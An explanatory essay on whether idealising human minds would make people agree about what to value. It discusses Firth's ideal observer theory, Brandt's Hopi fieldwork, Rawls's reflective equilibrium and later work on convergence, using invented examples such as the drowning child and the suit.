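# Would one way of idealising human minds give everyone the same answer about what to value?

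## What the question asks

Many philosophers explain what is good or right by asking what people would want, or approve of, if they were in a better position to judge. Someone who knew more and had time to reflect would probably want some different things from those she wants now, and these theories appeal to the improved wants. Philosophers call the imagined improvement idealisation. The dissertation *Ideals From A Distance* defines idealising as representing people, and the world they act in, as more perfect than they are. Some of these theories concern what is good for a single person, and others concern what is right for everyone. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the supporters of the first kind.

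None of this shows whether people who improved their judgement would agree. If two people start with different desires and convictions, better information and longer reflection might lead them to agree, or might make each more consistent in the outlook they already had. There is also more than one way to improve a judgement, and people who agree that reflection is good may disagree about how to do it.

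The simplest cases involve a desire that rests on a mistake. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. Sobel pairs this with a person who lacks a desire to eat pineapple only because he has never tasted it. Bernard Williams (1981) gives a starker example in *Internal and external reasons*, in which a man wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle he thinks holds gin holds petrol. He wants gin, and he also wants to drink what is in the bottle. If his belief is corrected, he loses the second desire but keeps the first. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although he thinks he has.

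Almost nobody objects to corrections like these, because the person already has an aim and the facts show that his desire does not serve it. Other corrections can change the aims themselves. Williams points out that someone may lose a desire after imagining concretely what fulfilling it would be like, and that imagination can also create new desires. A person may have to decide which of her conflicting commitments matters more to her. Or her moral convictions may contradict each other, so that she has to give one up, and perhaps no fact about the world settles which.

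An *idealisation procedure* is a specified way of improving a person's judgement (through more information, coherence, imagination or reflection) whose result, according to a theory, settles what is valuable or right. "What she would want if she thought about it" is not yet a specified procedure, because it leaves out how long she thinks, what she reads and whom she talks to. The person's *starting attitudes* are the desires, moral judgements and feelings she has before the procedure begins. Williams also includes loyalties, personal projects and patterns of emotional reaction, many of them unselfish. The *output* is the values or normative judgements (judgements about what one ought to do or has reason to do) that she holds once the procedure is complete.

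### Three claims

Write N(P, m) for the output of procedure P applied to mind m, where m includes the person's starting attitudes. The hope for a single answer then breaks up into three claims:

- The one-procedure claim: exactly one P is correct for everyone.
- Determinacy: for a given P, N(P, m) has only one value for each m.
- The one-answer claim: for a given P, N(P, m) is the same for every human m.

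Real agreement also requires determinacy, which means that the procedure has only one possible output for each person. Suppose that a procedure has a person hear every argument about how to live, but leaves the order open. If she would finish as an altruist after hearing the arguments in one order and as an egoist after hearing them in another, her output is path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which information, arguments or experiences arrive. N(P, m) is then a set of possible outputs. Even if every human being had the same set, two of them could still finish in different places. Writing a fixed order into the procedure restores determinacy, but it turns one procedure into many, one for each order, and somebody then has to say which order is correct.

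Even if there is only one correct way of idealising people, it need not give everyone the same answer. Suppose the only correct way to find out which ice cream is best for a person is to have her taste every flavour under good conditions. The result may well be chocolate for one person and vanilla for another.

The table sets out the possibilities, with V standing for some particular set of values.

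| | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct procedure | Everyone who follows the procedure arrives at V. | Each person's answer depends on her starting attitudes, or on the path she takes. |
| Several correct procedures | The procedures differ, but each of them takes everyone to V. | The answer varies with the procedure, and perhaps with the person as well. |

The bottom left cell shows that everyone could reach the same answer even if the one-procedure claim were false. Let P₁ be solitary reflection with full information and P₂ a very long discussion among people of every outlook. If N(P₁, m) = N(P₂, m) = V for every human m, nobody needs to choose between the two procedures. This requires agreement across procedures as well as across people. If P₁ took everyone to V and P₂ took everyone to a rival set W, the one-answer claim would hold for each procedure separately, but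 anyone who asked what to value would still get two answers.

### Two people and a suit

An invented example shows how much can turn on the procedure. Ruth and Colin both accept three claims:

(a) One must save a drowning child, even if doing so ruins an expensive suit.
(b) One may buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
(c) The two cases do not differ morally.

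The claims cannot all be true, because if the cases do not differ morally, the sacrifice is either required in both or optional in both. Suppose Ruth and Colin know all the relevant facts about suits, children and charities, so neither has a factual mistake to correct. They differ only in their confidence in each claim, measured from 0 to 1.

| | Confidence in (a) | Confidence in (b) | Confidence in (c) | Rule 1: drop the least confident claim | Rule 2: keep (c), then drop the weaker of the other two |
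|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | drops (b) | drops (b) |
| Colin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | drops (c) | drops (b) |

Under Rule 1, Ruth concludes that she may not buy the suit. Colin concludes that he may, and that there must be some moral difference between a child in front of him and a child far away. Under Rule 2, both give up the suit, so whether they agree depends on the rule.

Consistency alone does not determine the rule. At most two of the three claims can be true, so if confidence works like probability, a coherent person's figures cannot add up to more than 2. Ruth's and Colin's each add up to 2.3, so each of them must lower at least one figure, but the arithmetic does not determine which. A choice that facts and consistency leave open is a *free parameter* of the procedure.

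Even when one rule brings people to the same answer, another rule can bring them to a different one. Suppose that under Rule 3 people keep their verdicts on particular cases, (a) and (b), and drop the general claim that conflicts with them, (c). Ruth and Colin would then agree that one may buy the suit, whereas under Rule 2 they agree that one may not.

Rule 2 succeeded partly because Ruth and Colin were both surer of (a) than of (b). Under the same rule, Ines, whose confidences are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, keeps (c) and drops (a), and so decides that nobody is obliged to ruin a suit to save a drowning child. Most people would find that appalling, but Ines has followed the rule as faithfully as the others. Rule 1 has a small failure of determinacy, because it returns no single result for someone with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, whose two lowest claims tie.

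We could easily make Ines right by stipulating that nobody has deliberated properly until they accept (a). Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, observes that a philosopher can always secure agreement by building approved conclusions into the definition of proper deliberation. The one-answer claim then becomes true but uninteresting. It is substantial only if the procedure relies on *procedural rationality*, which is defined by how one reasons and doesn't require any particular conclusion. Its requirements include having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and making no errors in working out the means to one's ends.

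The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Rule 2 contains no conclusion about suits or children, so it counts as procedural, yet it favours general principles over verdicts on cases, which a person could reasonably reject. Similarly, a requirement to imagine other people's suffering vividly might be part of understanding the facts, or it might be a way of pushing everyone towards compassion. The more such requirements a procedure includes, the more likely agreement becomes, but the more reason there is to ask whether the agreement was built in from the start.

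### The same answer, and for whom

Two people can give "the same answer" in several senses, which Sobel distinguished in criticising Michael Smith's argument that the desires of fully rational people converge. Suppose you and I are sharing a cake. If we both want you to have the larger slice, we want the same state of the world. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we want the same kind of thing, and our desires have the same *de se* content (content that refers back to the person who has the desire). Agreement in the *de se* sense may give us a shared theory of what is worth having, but it doesn't settle who gets the larger slice. Perfectly idealised egoists would all give the same answer in this sense and still fight over who gets what.

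A weaker kind of agreement concerns what each person has reason to do. You and I could agree that Ruth has reason to choose chocolate and Colin has reason to choose vanilla, even if we share neither preference. Sobel notes that people can agree in this way however much their desires differ. People in the top right cell of the table, where each person's answer depends on her starting attitudes, could all reach this kind of agreement by accepting the same theory of reasons.

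Agreement also varies in detail. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* played very loud, or they may both merely want to hear music. Sobel calls such agreement thicker or thinner, and warns that some very thin agreement is probably always available. Perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life and avoid mistakes. Someone defending the one-answer claim could respond to each disagreement by describing the parties' values more vaguely until they matched, but if the descriptions became vague enough, the claim would settle no dispute at all. Agreement also varies in extent, since people might agree in detail about a few things and about nothing else. For Ruth and Colin, the useful test is whether their agreement settles what to do about the suit, and agreeing that they both care about children does not settle it.

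Differences in taste are less of an obstacle to agreement than they look. Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he opposes cruelty even in a case where he would want it. People with opposite tastes can agree that each should eat what he likes, so their answers match when stated conditionally. Opposed ideals can't be reconciled this way. Ideals also extend beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a case where they would no longer care about it, without thinking that anyone else must share the ideal. Complete agreement about what to value would have to cover these personal ideals too, so it requires much more than agreement about right and wrong.

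The answer also depends on who has to agree. Some philosophers make a claim about every possible rational agent, others only about human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard hold that moral obligations come from the nature of rational agency and so bind all rational beings. Sharon Street and others in the tradition of David Hume reply that one can conceive of an ideally coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He is a *coherent eccentric*, an imagined agent with bizarre values who makes no mistake of fact, logic or consistency.

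If a coherent eccentric is possible, rationality alone does not lead all agents to the same values. Humans might still converge, because they share a biology and many of the same needs and emotions. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar view from Dale Dorsey, who derives universal moral reasons from humanity's shared evaluative nature and denies that they rest on rationality alone. A coherent eccentric counts against this view only if a human mind could become one. The claim that humans would converge is therefore weaker and safer than the claim that all possible agents would. Studies of actual people also bear on it directly, while they hardly bear on the broader claim.

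"Every human being" is better read as including people who might have lived, with the upbringings and temperaments that humans can have. Sobel remarks that if only actual humans had to agree, we could make ourselves right by killing the dissenters. On the broader reading, one person who would disagree even after idealisation refutes the claim, although "almost everyone would agree" could still be true and would be a considerable result.

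### Making value or tracking it

Even if everybody's output were V, there would be two explanations of how that output relates to what is valuable. On the *constitutive view*, V is valuable because idealised people would value it. Idealisation would then be much like a properly run election, which makes somebody the winner when there was no winner beforehand. On the *tracking view*, idealised people would value V because it is valuable independently of them. On this view, idealisation is more like a properly run trial, which aims at a fact fixed beforehand, namely whether the defendant did it.

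Korsgaard calls the two positions procedural realism and substantive realism. In procedural realism, moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, while in substantive realism the procedures are correct because they lead to truths that hold independently of them. Sobel applies the same contrast to a person's own good. Those who base it on her desires hold that the desires ground what is good for her and do not merely track it. David Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* discusses the wider family of theories on which facts about value or duty consist in facts about our responses. Enoch notes that defenders of these theories rarely count every actual response and privilege some over others, which is what idealisation does.

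Agreement on V would be compatible with either view, but the two lead to different expectations. If there are independent truths about value and idealised people can perceive them, agreement is about as surprising as agreement among competent surveyors on the height of a mountain. On the constitutive view, agreement would have to come from something in the procedure or something that people already share, as it did when Rule 2 brought Ruth and Colin together. If two people finish with incompatible judgements about the same question, then on the tracking view at least one of them is wrong, however well she reasoned, but on a constitutive view that ties value to each person's own output, both may be right, each about what is valuable for her.

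The views also differ over how to choose a procedure. If there is already a true answer about whether Colin may buy the suit, the best of Rules 1, 2 and 3 is the one most likely to give that answer. On the constitutive view, there is no true answer until the correct rule is in place, so we cannot choose the rule for its accuracy. Enoch uses this point to challenge holders of the constitutive view to explain why they should idealise at all.

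## Firth's ideal observer and Brandt's objection, 1952–1989

David Hume had a practical answer to Enoch's question of why anyone who holds the constitutive view should idealise at all. Hume thought that moral approval grows out of sympathy, which makes us feel pleasure or pain at the thought of other people's. But sympathy varies with a person's position, and a stranger's pain on the other side of the world moves us less than a neighbour's. If we each judged people's characters from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss anybody's character. Hume held that we avoid this by judging from a "general point of view" that takes in the viewpoints of many people. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, reads this correction as a way for the members of a society to coordinate. On that reading, people need the general point of view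 to talk to each other, whether or not it reveals a moral fact that was already there.

Adam Smith made a similar correction with a different account of sympathy, which Harman prefers to Hume's in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (1986). Smith's impartial spectator imagines being in another person's situation and compares his imagined reaction with the person's actual one. If a man is distraught over a scratched knee, the spectator may understand exactly how upset he is. But the spectator would not react that way himself, so he does not sympathise or approve.

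Hume and Smith both correct for personal position but arrive at different moralities. According to Harman, Hume's theory leads to a form of utilitarianism (the view that what matters morally is how much happiness or unhappiness results), because his spectators are pleased only by happiness. Smith's spectators admire self-control and do not simply add up pleasures and pains. They also absorb the conventions around them, because a spectator who imagines how he would react draws on how people usually react. Two impartial spectators from societies with different mourning customs could therefore disagree about how much grief is proper.

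### What a moral statement means for Firth

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951, more often dated 1952) used the spectator to analyse what moral statements mean. On Firth's analysis, calling an act wrong means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can call disapproval. "Ideal" is used here as in "ideal gas". No ideal observer has to exist, because the claim is about how one would react if it did.

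Harman compares theories of this kind with a familiar theory of colour, on which an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. An act can be wrong even if nobody witnessed it, just as a red car is still red in a dark garage. Harman also points out that if impartial spectators studied an act with bad consequences, it might do enough good as an example to become the right thing to do. The spectators must therefore judge the act as it actually was and ignore any effects of their own attention.

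The observer's reaction has to be more like a feeling than a belief that the act is wrong, because a definition of "wrong" that relied on that belief would contain the word it is supposed to explain. Firth's analysis therefore belongs with the constitutive view, on which cruelty is wrong because ideal observers would disapprove of it. They must disapprove for some reason other than its wrongness.

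Firth called his analysis absolutist, meaning that it isn't relativistic. Campbell explains that, for Firth, a statement is relativistic if it essentially contains words such as "I", whose meaning changes with the speaker. "I disapprove of lying" is about Ruth when Ruth says it and about Colin when Colin does. "Any ideal observer would disapprove of lying" means the same thing whoever says it, so if Ruth asserts it and Colin denies it, they contradict each other, as people seem to do when they argue about right and wrong. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground. Theories that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind often have trouble explaining how two communities can really disagree, but the paper argues that Firth's doesn't.

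### The traits of the ideal observer

Firth chose the observer's traits by looking at the reasons people already give for distrusting moral judges, including themselves. We discount the opinion of someone who hasn't heard the facts, for example, or who stands to profit from the verdict. Firth described an observer to whom none of these reasons could apply.

Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts. The definition would be circular if the observer also knew which acts were wrong. Brandt later thought the theory didn't need omniscience, and proposed a way of picking out the relevant facts without using moral terms.

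The observer also has unlimited powers of imagination, which Firth called omnipercipience. Knowing that a famine has killed a million people is different from grasping what it was like for any of them. Firth attributes to other moralists the suggestion that we treat strangers worse than brothers largely because we can't picture strangers' joys and sorrows as vividly.

Disinterest and dispassion guard against bias. A disinterested observer has no interests directed at particular people or things as such. He may want children to be fed, but he can't want one child fed first because she is his daughter. A dispassionate observer lacks the corresponding emotions, such as jealousy or a personal grudge. *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* argues instead that the being whose reactions count must be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within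 human reach.

The observer is consistent in that he always reacts to the same act in the same way. He is normal in every other respect.

Firth considered adding love and compassion to the ideal observer's traits and decided against it. He granted that they might make someone a better person, but he did not think they necessarily made him a better judge. He thought that whatever they contribute to his judgement comes from the knowledge and disinterest that tend to accompany them, and the ideal observer already had those traits. Later philosophers often overlooked this omission. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare cites Firth for the view that the ideal observer is equally benevolent to everyone.

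The omission makes Firth's theory a better test of the claim that idealising human minds would give everyone the same answer about what to value, because the traits he gives the observer mostly concern how it judges and do not include a concern for everyone's happiness.

### If two ideal observers react differently

In Firth's theory, an act is wrong only if every possible ideal observer would disapprove of it, which is what "any" ideal observer means. The one-answer claim therefore has to hold for each wrong act, although it need not hold for every act. The consistency trait gives each observer a single reaction to each act, which amounts to determinacy, but it does not make different observers react alike.

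Suppose that Ruth would disapprove of children keeping a wild bird tied to a string if she had all the traits of Firth's ideal observer, and that Colin, with the same traits, would not mind. The table compares Firth's analysis with a relativised version, in which each speaker is talking about how he or she would react as an ideal observer.

| What "it is wrong" means | Ruth: "It is wrong" | Colin: "It is not wrong" | Do they contradict each other? |
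|---|---|---|---|
| Any ideal observer would disapprove | False | True | Yes |
| I would disapprove if I were an ideal observer | True | True | No |

Colin seems to win on Firth's analysis, but he gains little, because "it is right" is also false if it means that any ideal observer would approve. The act is then neither right nor wrong. On the relativised version, both Ruth and Colin can speak truly, but their quarrel becomes a misunderstanding, because each has reported something about themselves.

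Under Firth's standard, one dissenting observer is also enough to stop an act from being wrong. If an ideal observer could know every fact about torture, picture the pain perfectly, have no stake in the matter and remain unmoved, then not every ideal observer would disapprove of torture, and on his account torture would not be wrong. Such an observer closely resembles Street's Caligula, the coherent eccentric from the previous section, and normality is the only one of Firth's traits that looks capable of excluding him.

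### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt had been thinking about real ethical disagreement for years, so his doubts about agreement did not depend on imaginary beings. He published *The significance of differences of ethical opinion for ethical rationalism* (1944) before he studied the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. He asked Hopi informants for their moral verdicts on particular kinds of conduct, tried to find out which beliefs lay behind them, and reported the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

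Brandt's best-known case concerned the treatment of animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as pets on a string. They played roughly with the birds, which seldom lived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Most of his American readers would have called this cruel.

A difference like this often rests on a disagreement about the facts. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel nothing, they and Brandt's readers might have agreed that causing needless pain is wrong but disagreed about where there was pain. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. His informants did not regard animals as insensitive, and he found no belief that animals are rewarded after death to make up for their suffering. If anything, he thought, the Hopi saw animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. He concluded that the two groups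 differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering, and that people can judge the same thing differently while holding the same beliefs about it.

Brandt applied this to Firth's theory in a 1955 article. Firth's traits remove ignorance, poor imagination and bias, but they don't require an observer to lose attitudes that come from upbringing. Disinterest and dispassion don't help in the bird case. They remove attitudes towards particular individuals, such as a man's fondness for his own daughter, but "Children may play roughly with birds" mentions no particular child or bird, so a person can accept or hate it with perfect impartiality. Brandt therefore favoured a relativised version of the theory, which Campbell compares to Edward Westermarck's relativism.

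Some of Brandt's fieldwork also favours Firth. Some of the Hopi were amazed at the suggestion that ethical questions might have no right answer. They evidently didn't think they were merely describing Hopi reactions, so Firth's absolutism fits the way they talked. Still, ideal observers might disagree even if everyone talks as though all such observers would agree.

Firth published a reply to Brandt in the same volume of the journal. His analysis allows two defences. One is to accept that ideal observers might disagree about some acts and that moral statements about those acts would then be false. This is consistent, and it might be attractive for a few marginal cases, since it is not obvious that every moral question has an answer. But it becomes less attractive as the disagreements multiply. If ideal observers disagree about animals, punishment and what we owe to strangers, hardly anything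 people argue about would be right or wrong.

The other defence is that neither Brandt's informants nor his readers were ideal observers. Even when somebody clearly believes that birds feel pain, it is hard to establish in an interview how vividly he pictures what the bird goes through. Perhaps anyone who pictured it perfectly would want the game to stop. The Hopi case therefore can't refute Firth outright. But this defence is weaker than it first seems, because it explains the difference between the two groups only if Americans imagined the suffering of animals better than the Hopi did. Brandt's finding about how close the Hopi felt to animals suggests, if anything, the opposite.

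There are other reasons for caution about the evidence. Adults may tolerate things in children's play that they would condemn in one another, and a visitor can misunderstand what an activity means to those taking part. One researcher's interviews in one community could not settle how every fully informed human being would react. But Brandt did establish that people who agree that the animal feels pain can still judge the act differently, which removed the easiest explanation of why ideal observers would agree.

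### Taliaferro and Carson on imagination

The dispute started up again in the 1980s, when Thomas Carson defended a relativised ideal observer theory. Charles Taliaferro published two papers in response to him in 1988. *Relativising the Ideal Observer Theory* criticised Carson's version and defended an objectivist one, in which moral truth does not vary with the speaker. *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer* answered further criticism from Carson and from Jonathan Harrison, and argued that the theory suits environmental ethics because it is not centred on human beings. Carson replied in 1989 with a paper whose title asks *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?*

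A single possible pair of ideal observers who react differently to the same act would show that ideal observers could disagree. Showing that they couldn't is harder, because it requires proving that their traits rule out every such pair. Brandt's case suggests that knowledge alone won't rule them out, and disinterest and dispassion leave general attitudes unchanged, so imagination is the trait most likely to do it.

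As ideal observers, Ruth and Colin would imagine the bird's terror as vividly as the bird feels it. One could argue that nobody can do this and remain indifferent, because feeling terror already involves wanting it to end. Colin's indifference would then mean that he had not imagined the terror properly and so was not an ideal observer. If the same holds for every kind of suffering, imagination might lead observers from very different backgrounds to agree.

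Imagining someone's pain probably doesn't, by its nature, make a person want it to stop. A torturer may know precisely how his victim feels and use that knowledge to choose his methods. We could say that he doesn't *fully* imagine the pain unless he also wants it to stop, but that would build compassion into the meaning of "imagine", and Firth deliberately left compassion off his list of the ideal observer's traits.

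Even if vivid imagination always brings concern, the observer must still decide how much each concern should count. He imagines the child's delight as vividly as the bird's terror, so he wants the delight to continue and the terror to end. One observer might weigh the two by their intensity. Another might follow Smith and ask whether delight is a fitting reaction to a frightened animal, and so might give the child's pleasure no weight, however intense it was. Both have imagined everything there is to imagine, which leaves the choice between their methods open. The answer to Carson's question therefore seems to be yes, at least for the traits we have tested so far. Imagination may well narrow the disagreements among actual people, who imagine each other badly, but Firth's "any" requires all ideal observers to agree.

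### What "otherwise normal" adds

Normality is the one remaining trait of the ideal observer that might produce agreement. Much depends on this trait, though it sounds modest. Harman notes that any theory of this kind has to explain why the observer cares about what people do. Knowledge, imagination and freedom from bias do not explain it, since a being could have all three and feel nothing about anybody. The requirement that the observer be "otherwise normal" therefore has to supply the ordinary feelings that make it react at all.

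"Normal" could mean typical. An observer would then have the feelings that most people have, and the man who is unmoved by torture would be excluded because he is unusual. But this makes moral truth depend on which feelings are most common. If attitudes like those of Brandt's informants became typical of the species, an observer with typical attitudes would stop objecting to the treatment of the birds, and that treatment would stop being wrong. Typical feelings also differ between populations. The typical Hopi adult and the typical New Yorker of 1954 had different attitudes to animals, and someone would have to decide whose attitudes set the standard.

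If "normal" means only "within the human range", the trait does not favour one culture over another. It requires the ordinary human capacities for affection, anger, sympathy and disgust, and does not specify how strong they must be or what they must be directed at. This may exclude some of the stranger coherent eccentrics, but the Hopi and the New Yorkers are all normal in this sense, so Brandt's objection stands.

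On a third reading, "normal" means healthy, or working as it should. This sense causes little trouble when we apply it to colour vision. A colour-blind man can't tell apart objects that other people easily sort, so we can show that he is missing something without first agreeing on what colour the objects are. We have no similar test for the observer who is unmoved by torture. By stipulation he knows every fact and can imagine every experience, so the only test he fails is the moral one. To call him defective is to say that he ought to care, which is a moral judgement, and the analysis was supposed to explain what moral judgements mean.

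The trait therefore builds agreement into the theory without justification on two of its three readings. The first reading favours whatever most people happen to feel, and the third favours whatever the theorist thinks they should feel. The second reading does not build in agreement, so the disagreement Brandt pointed out remains.

Campbell does not use the word "normal" in his own theory. His observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, and otherwise has the simplest psychology that those traits require. Benevolence means an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Campbell can define this without moral terms, so he has a reply to the charge of circularity, which Harrison had made in 1971 against giving the observer substantive character traits. Removing upbringing and temperament also leaves two observers much less to disagree about.

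The agreement now comes explicitly from the assumption that the observer is benevolent, and people who find the results unattractive can object to that assumption. Campbell's observer leads to a non-standard utilitarianism and to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Campbell argues that we should embrace this conclusion. Someone who can't accept it, despite making no mistake of fact or logic, can reply that an ideal observer need not care about welfare alone.

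## Reflective equilibrium and different starting points, 1951–2026

Someone who accepts a utilitarian principle but rejects the Repugnant Conclusion it implies has to change one of those views. John Rawls developed a method for deciding which, in which a person adjusts her particular judgements and her general principles until they fit together. In 1971 he named the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*. The method is much less demanding than Firth's theory, since nobody has to know every fact or imagine every experience perfectly. But people start from the moral judgements they already have, and these differ from person to person.

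### From competent judges to wide equilibrium

Rawls published an early version in 1951 as "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". He described competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know how the world works, are reasonable and understand the interests at stake with sympathy. He proposed to collect these judges' considered judgements about real cases, then find principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts. A verdict counted as considered only if the judge had looked into the facts, felt certain and had nothing to gain. According to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, Rawls also required that the judge had not consciously applied a principle, though he later dropped this condition. The condition guards against circular support. If Ruth condemns a lie only because she has worked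 out that it lowers total happiness, her verdict is not independent evidence for utilitarianism.

Rawls also counted a verdict only if competent judges at other times and places had given the same verdict on similar cases. Because this excluded verdicts on which judges disagreed, the 1951 procedure could not show whether people with different outlooks would come to agree.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls dropped the panel of judges and wrote that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the author and the reader counted. Each person now starts from her own considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes these as judgements she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for these judgements. Where a principle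 and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, checks how the change affects her other views, and continues until nothing conflicts.

In a *narrow* equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best match their initial judgements and revises the few judgements that don't fit. Colin, who treats the near child and the distant one differently, could adopt a principle on which distance matters, and stop there. A *wide* equilibrium would require him to consider every principle his judgements might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and what his views on psychology, economics or personal identity imply about them. He might then abandon the judgement he began with. Rawls favoured the wide version, though he doubted that anyone could complete it.

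Narrow equilibrium changes people's judgements so little that it will usually preserve their initial disagreements, so any hope of agreement rests on the wide version. Even then, the result may depend heavily on which judgements people include. Rawls suggested discarding any that a person makes hesitantly. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who also feels some hesitant pull towards equality and liberty. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones he shares with his opponents. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can do without Rawls's filter.

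In 1971 Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium, and declined to speculate. He took for granted that people who reached equilibrium would either hold roughly the same principles or divide along a few main lines, represented by the traditional moral doctrines. In 1974 he allowed that if everyone reached a wide equilibrium, they might all accept the same moral conception or still hold opposing ones. He therefore left open whether the procedure he had done most to develop would give everyone the same answer.

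### Daniels on background theories

Norman Daniels was more hopeful. In "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), he argued that the wide version would make moral disagreements easier to resolve. In a narrow equilibrium, a dispute soon reaches a stalemate, because Ruth's principles fit her judgements and Colin's fit his. In a wide equilibrium, each of them also has to defend those principles with background theories, for instance about what a person is or the role of morality in society. Some moral disagreements would then rest on disagreements about these theories, which people may be better able to settle.

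For example, utilitarians allow a large benefit to some people to outweigh a burden on others, much as a patient accepts a painful operation for the sake of her later health. Their critics reply that different people are not parts of one life. The dispute depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time, and some arguments about this don't start from opinions about redistribution. If Ruth and Colin came to agree about personal identity, they might disagree less about sacrifice.

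For this to work, the background theory needs independent support. Daniels required it to draw at least partly on judgements other than the ones the moral principles already match. Suppose a man is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and for that reason alone accepts the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If he then cites the theory to support his conviction, his argument is circular. Someone who didn't share the conviction would have no reason to accept the theory, so the original disagreement would reappear as a disagreement about the theory.

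Daniels's requirement rules out this circle, but it does not ensure that independently supported theories agree. Two people might differ about free will for reasons unrelated to justice, and a wide equilibrium could then leave them disagreeing more than a narrow one would. His argument works best for moral disputes with a hidden cause outside morality. Brandt looked for such a cause in the case of the Hopi children's birds and did not find one. Daniels also did not think that agreement alone would prove a moral view objective, because people might agree only through some quirk of human psychology.

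### The same start and different ends

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath separated two questions in a 2010 paper, "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" The first is whether a single person, starting from her own judgements, would reach only one equilibrium (determinacy, which they called intrapersonal convergence). The second is whether different people would reach the same equilibrium (interpersonal convergence). Agreement requires determinacy, but each person could have exactly one equilibrium and still not share it with anyone else. Kelly and McGrath granted determinacy for the sake of argument but denied that agreement follows, because people begin with different judgements and may still differ after reflection. For example, Ines could reflect without a single mistake and still hold her initial view that nobody has to ruin a suit to save a drowning child.

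One could conclude that the method is defective, since a good method of inquiry should lead rational people who follow it perfectly to the same conclusions. Kelly and McGrath proposed admitting only starting judgements that a person is justified in holding. That might exclude Ines's, but somebody would have to decide which judgements are justified before reflection begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method reject the proposal for this reason. They think the process itself should determine what counts as justified. If the restriction did produce agreement, much of that agreement would be due to the restriction rather than to reflection.

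Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, accept the gap between the two kinds of convergence but explain it differently. They argue that even people with the same starting point can reach different conclusions, because the method does not specify what to do when an intuition conflicts with a principle. A person may ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or change how closely a case must match it.

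In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no answers, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. In an invented example, we describe a lie by asking whether it spares someone's feelings, whether it is about something trivial, whether the liar gains nothing, and whether it is a joke. Ruth and Colin both start with the rule that a lie is permissible if it differs in at most one answer from praising a friend's ugly hat (yes, yes, yes, no). They then consider an April Fool's lie about the weather (no, yes, yes, yes). Both feel that this lie is permissible, but their rule forbids it because it differs from the hat lie in two answers.

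| Response to the conflict | Resulting rule | Kinds of lie permitted, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the intuition | At most one difference from the hat lie | 5 |
| Loosen the limit | At most two differences from the hat lie | 11 |
| Make a pointless fib the central case (no, yes, yes, no) | At most one difference from the pointless fib | 5 |
| Make a kind joke the central case (yes, yes, yes, yes) | At most one difference from the kind joke | 5 |

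Suppose Ruth makes the pointless fib her central case and Colin makes the kind joke his. Each has changed the central case as little as possible, and both new rules permit the hat lie and the April Fool's lie. But although Ruth and Colin began with the same rule, considered the same case and had the same intuition about it, they now give opposite verdicts on six of the sixteen kinds of lie. Ruth, for instance, permits pointless fibs, which Colin forbids.

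Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten such agents, using cases with five features. This gives 32 possible cases and 128 possible equilibria, leaving aside those that accept every case or none. The agents did not talk to each other, and the process guaranteed that each would reach an equilibrium. Unless they had a lot in common, the ten agents reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents who shared a starting rule converged more, but they still diverged, and the more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to respond differently.

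The agents came close to full agreement only when they started from the same rule, had the same habits of deliberation, agreed on which features matter most, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that real people ever share so much. They also gave the agents orderly intuitions, so that all the cases the agents were inclined to accept had some feature in common. This helped only when the agents had intuitions about a tenth of the cases or fewer.

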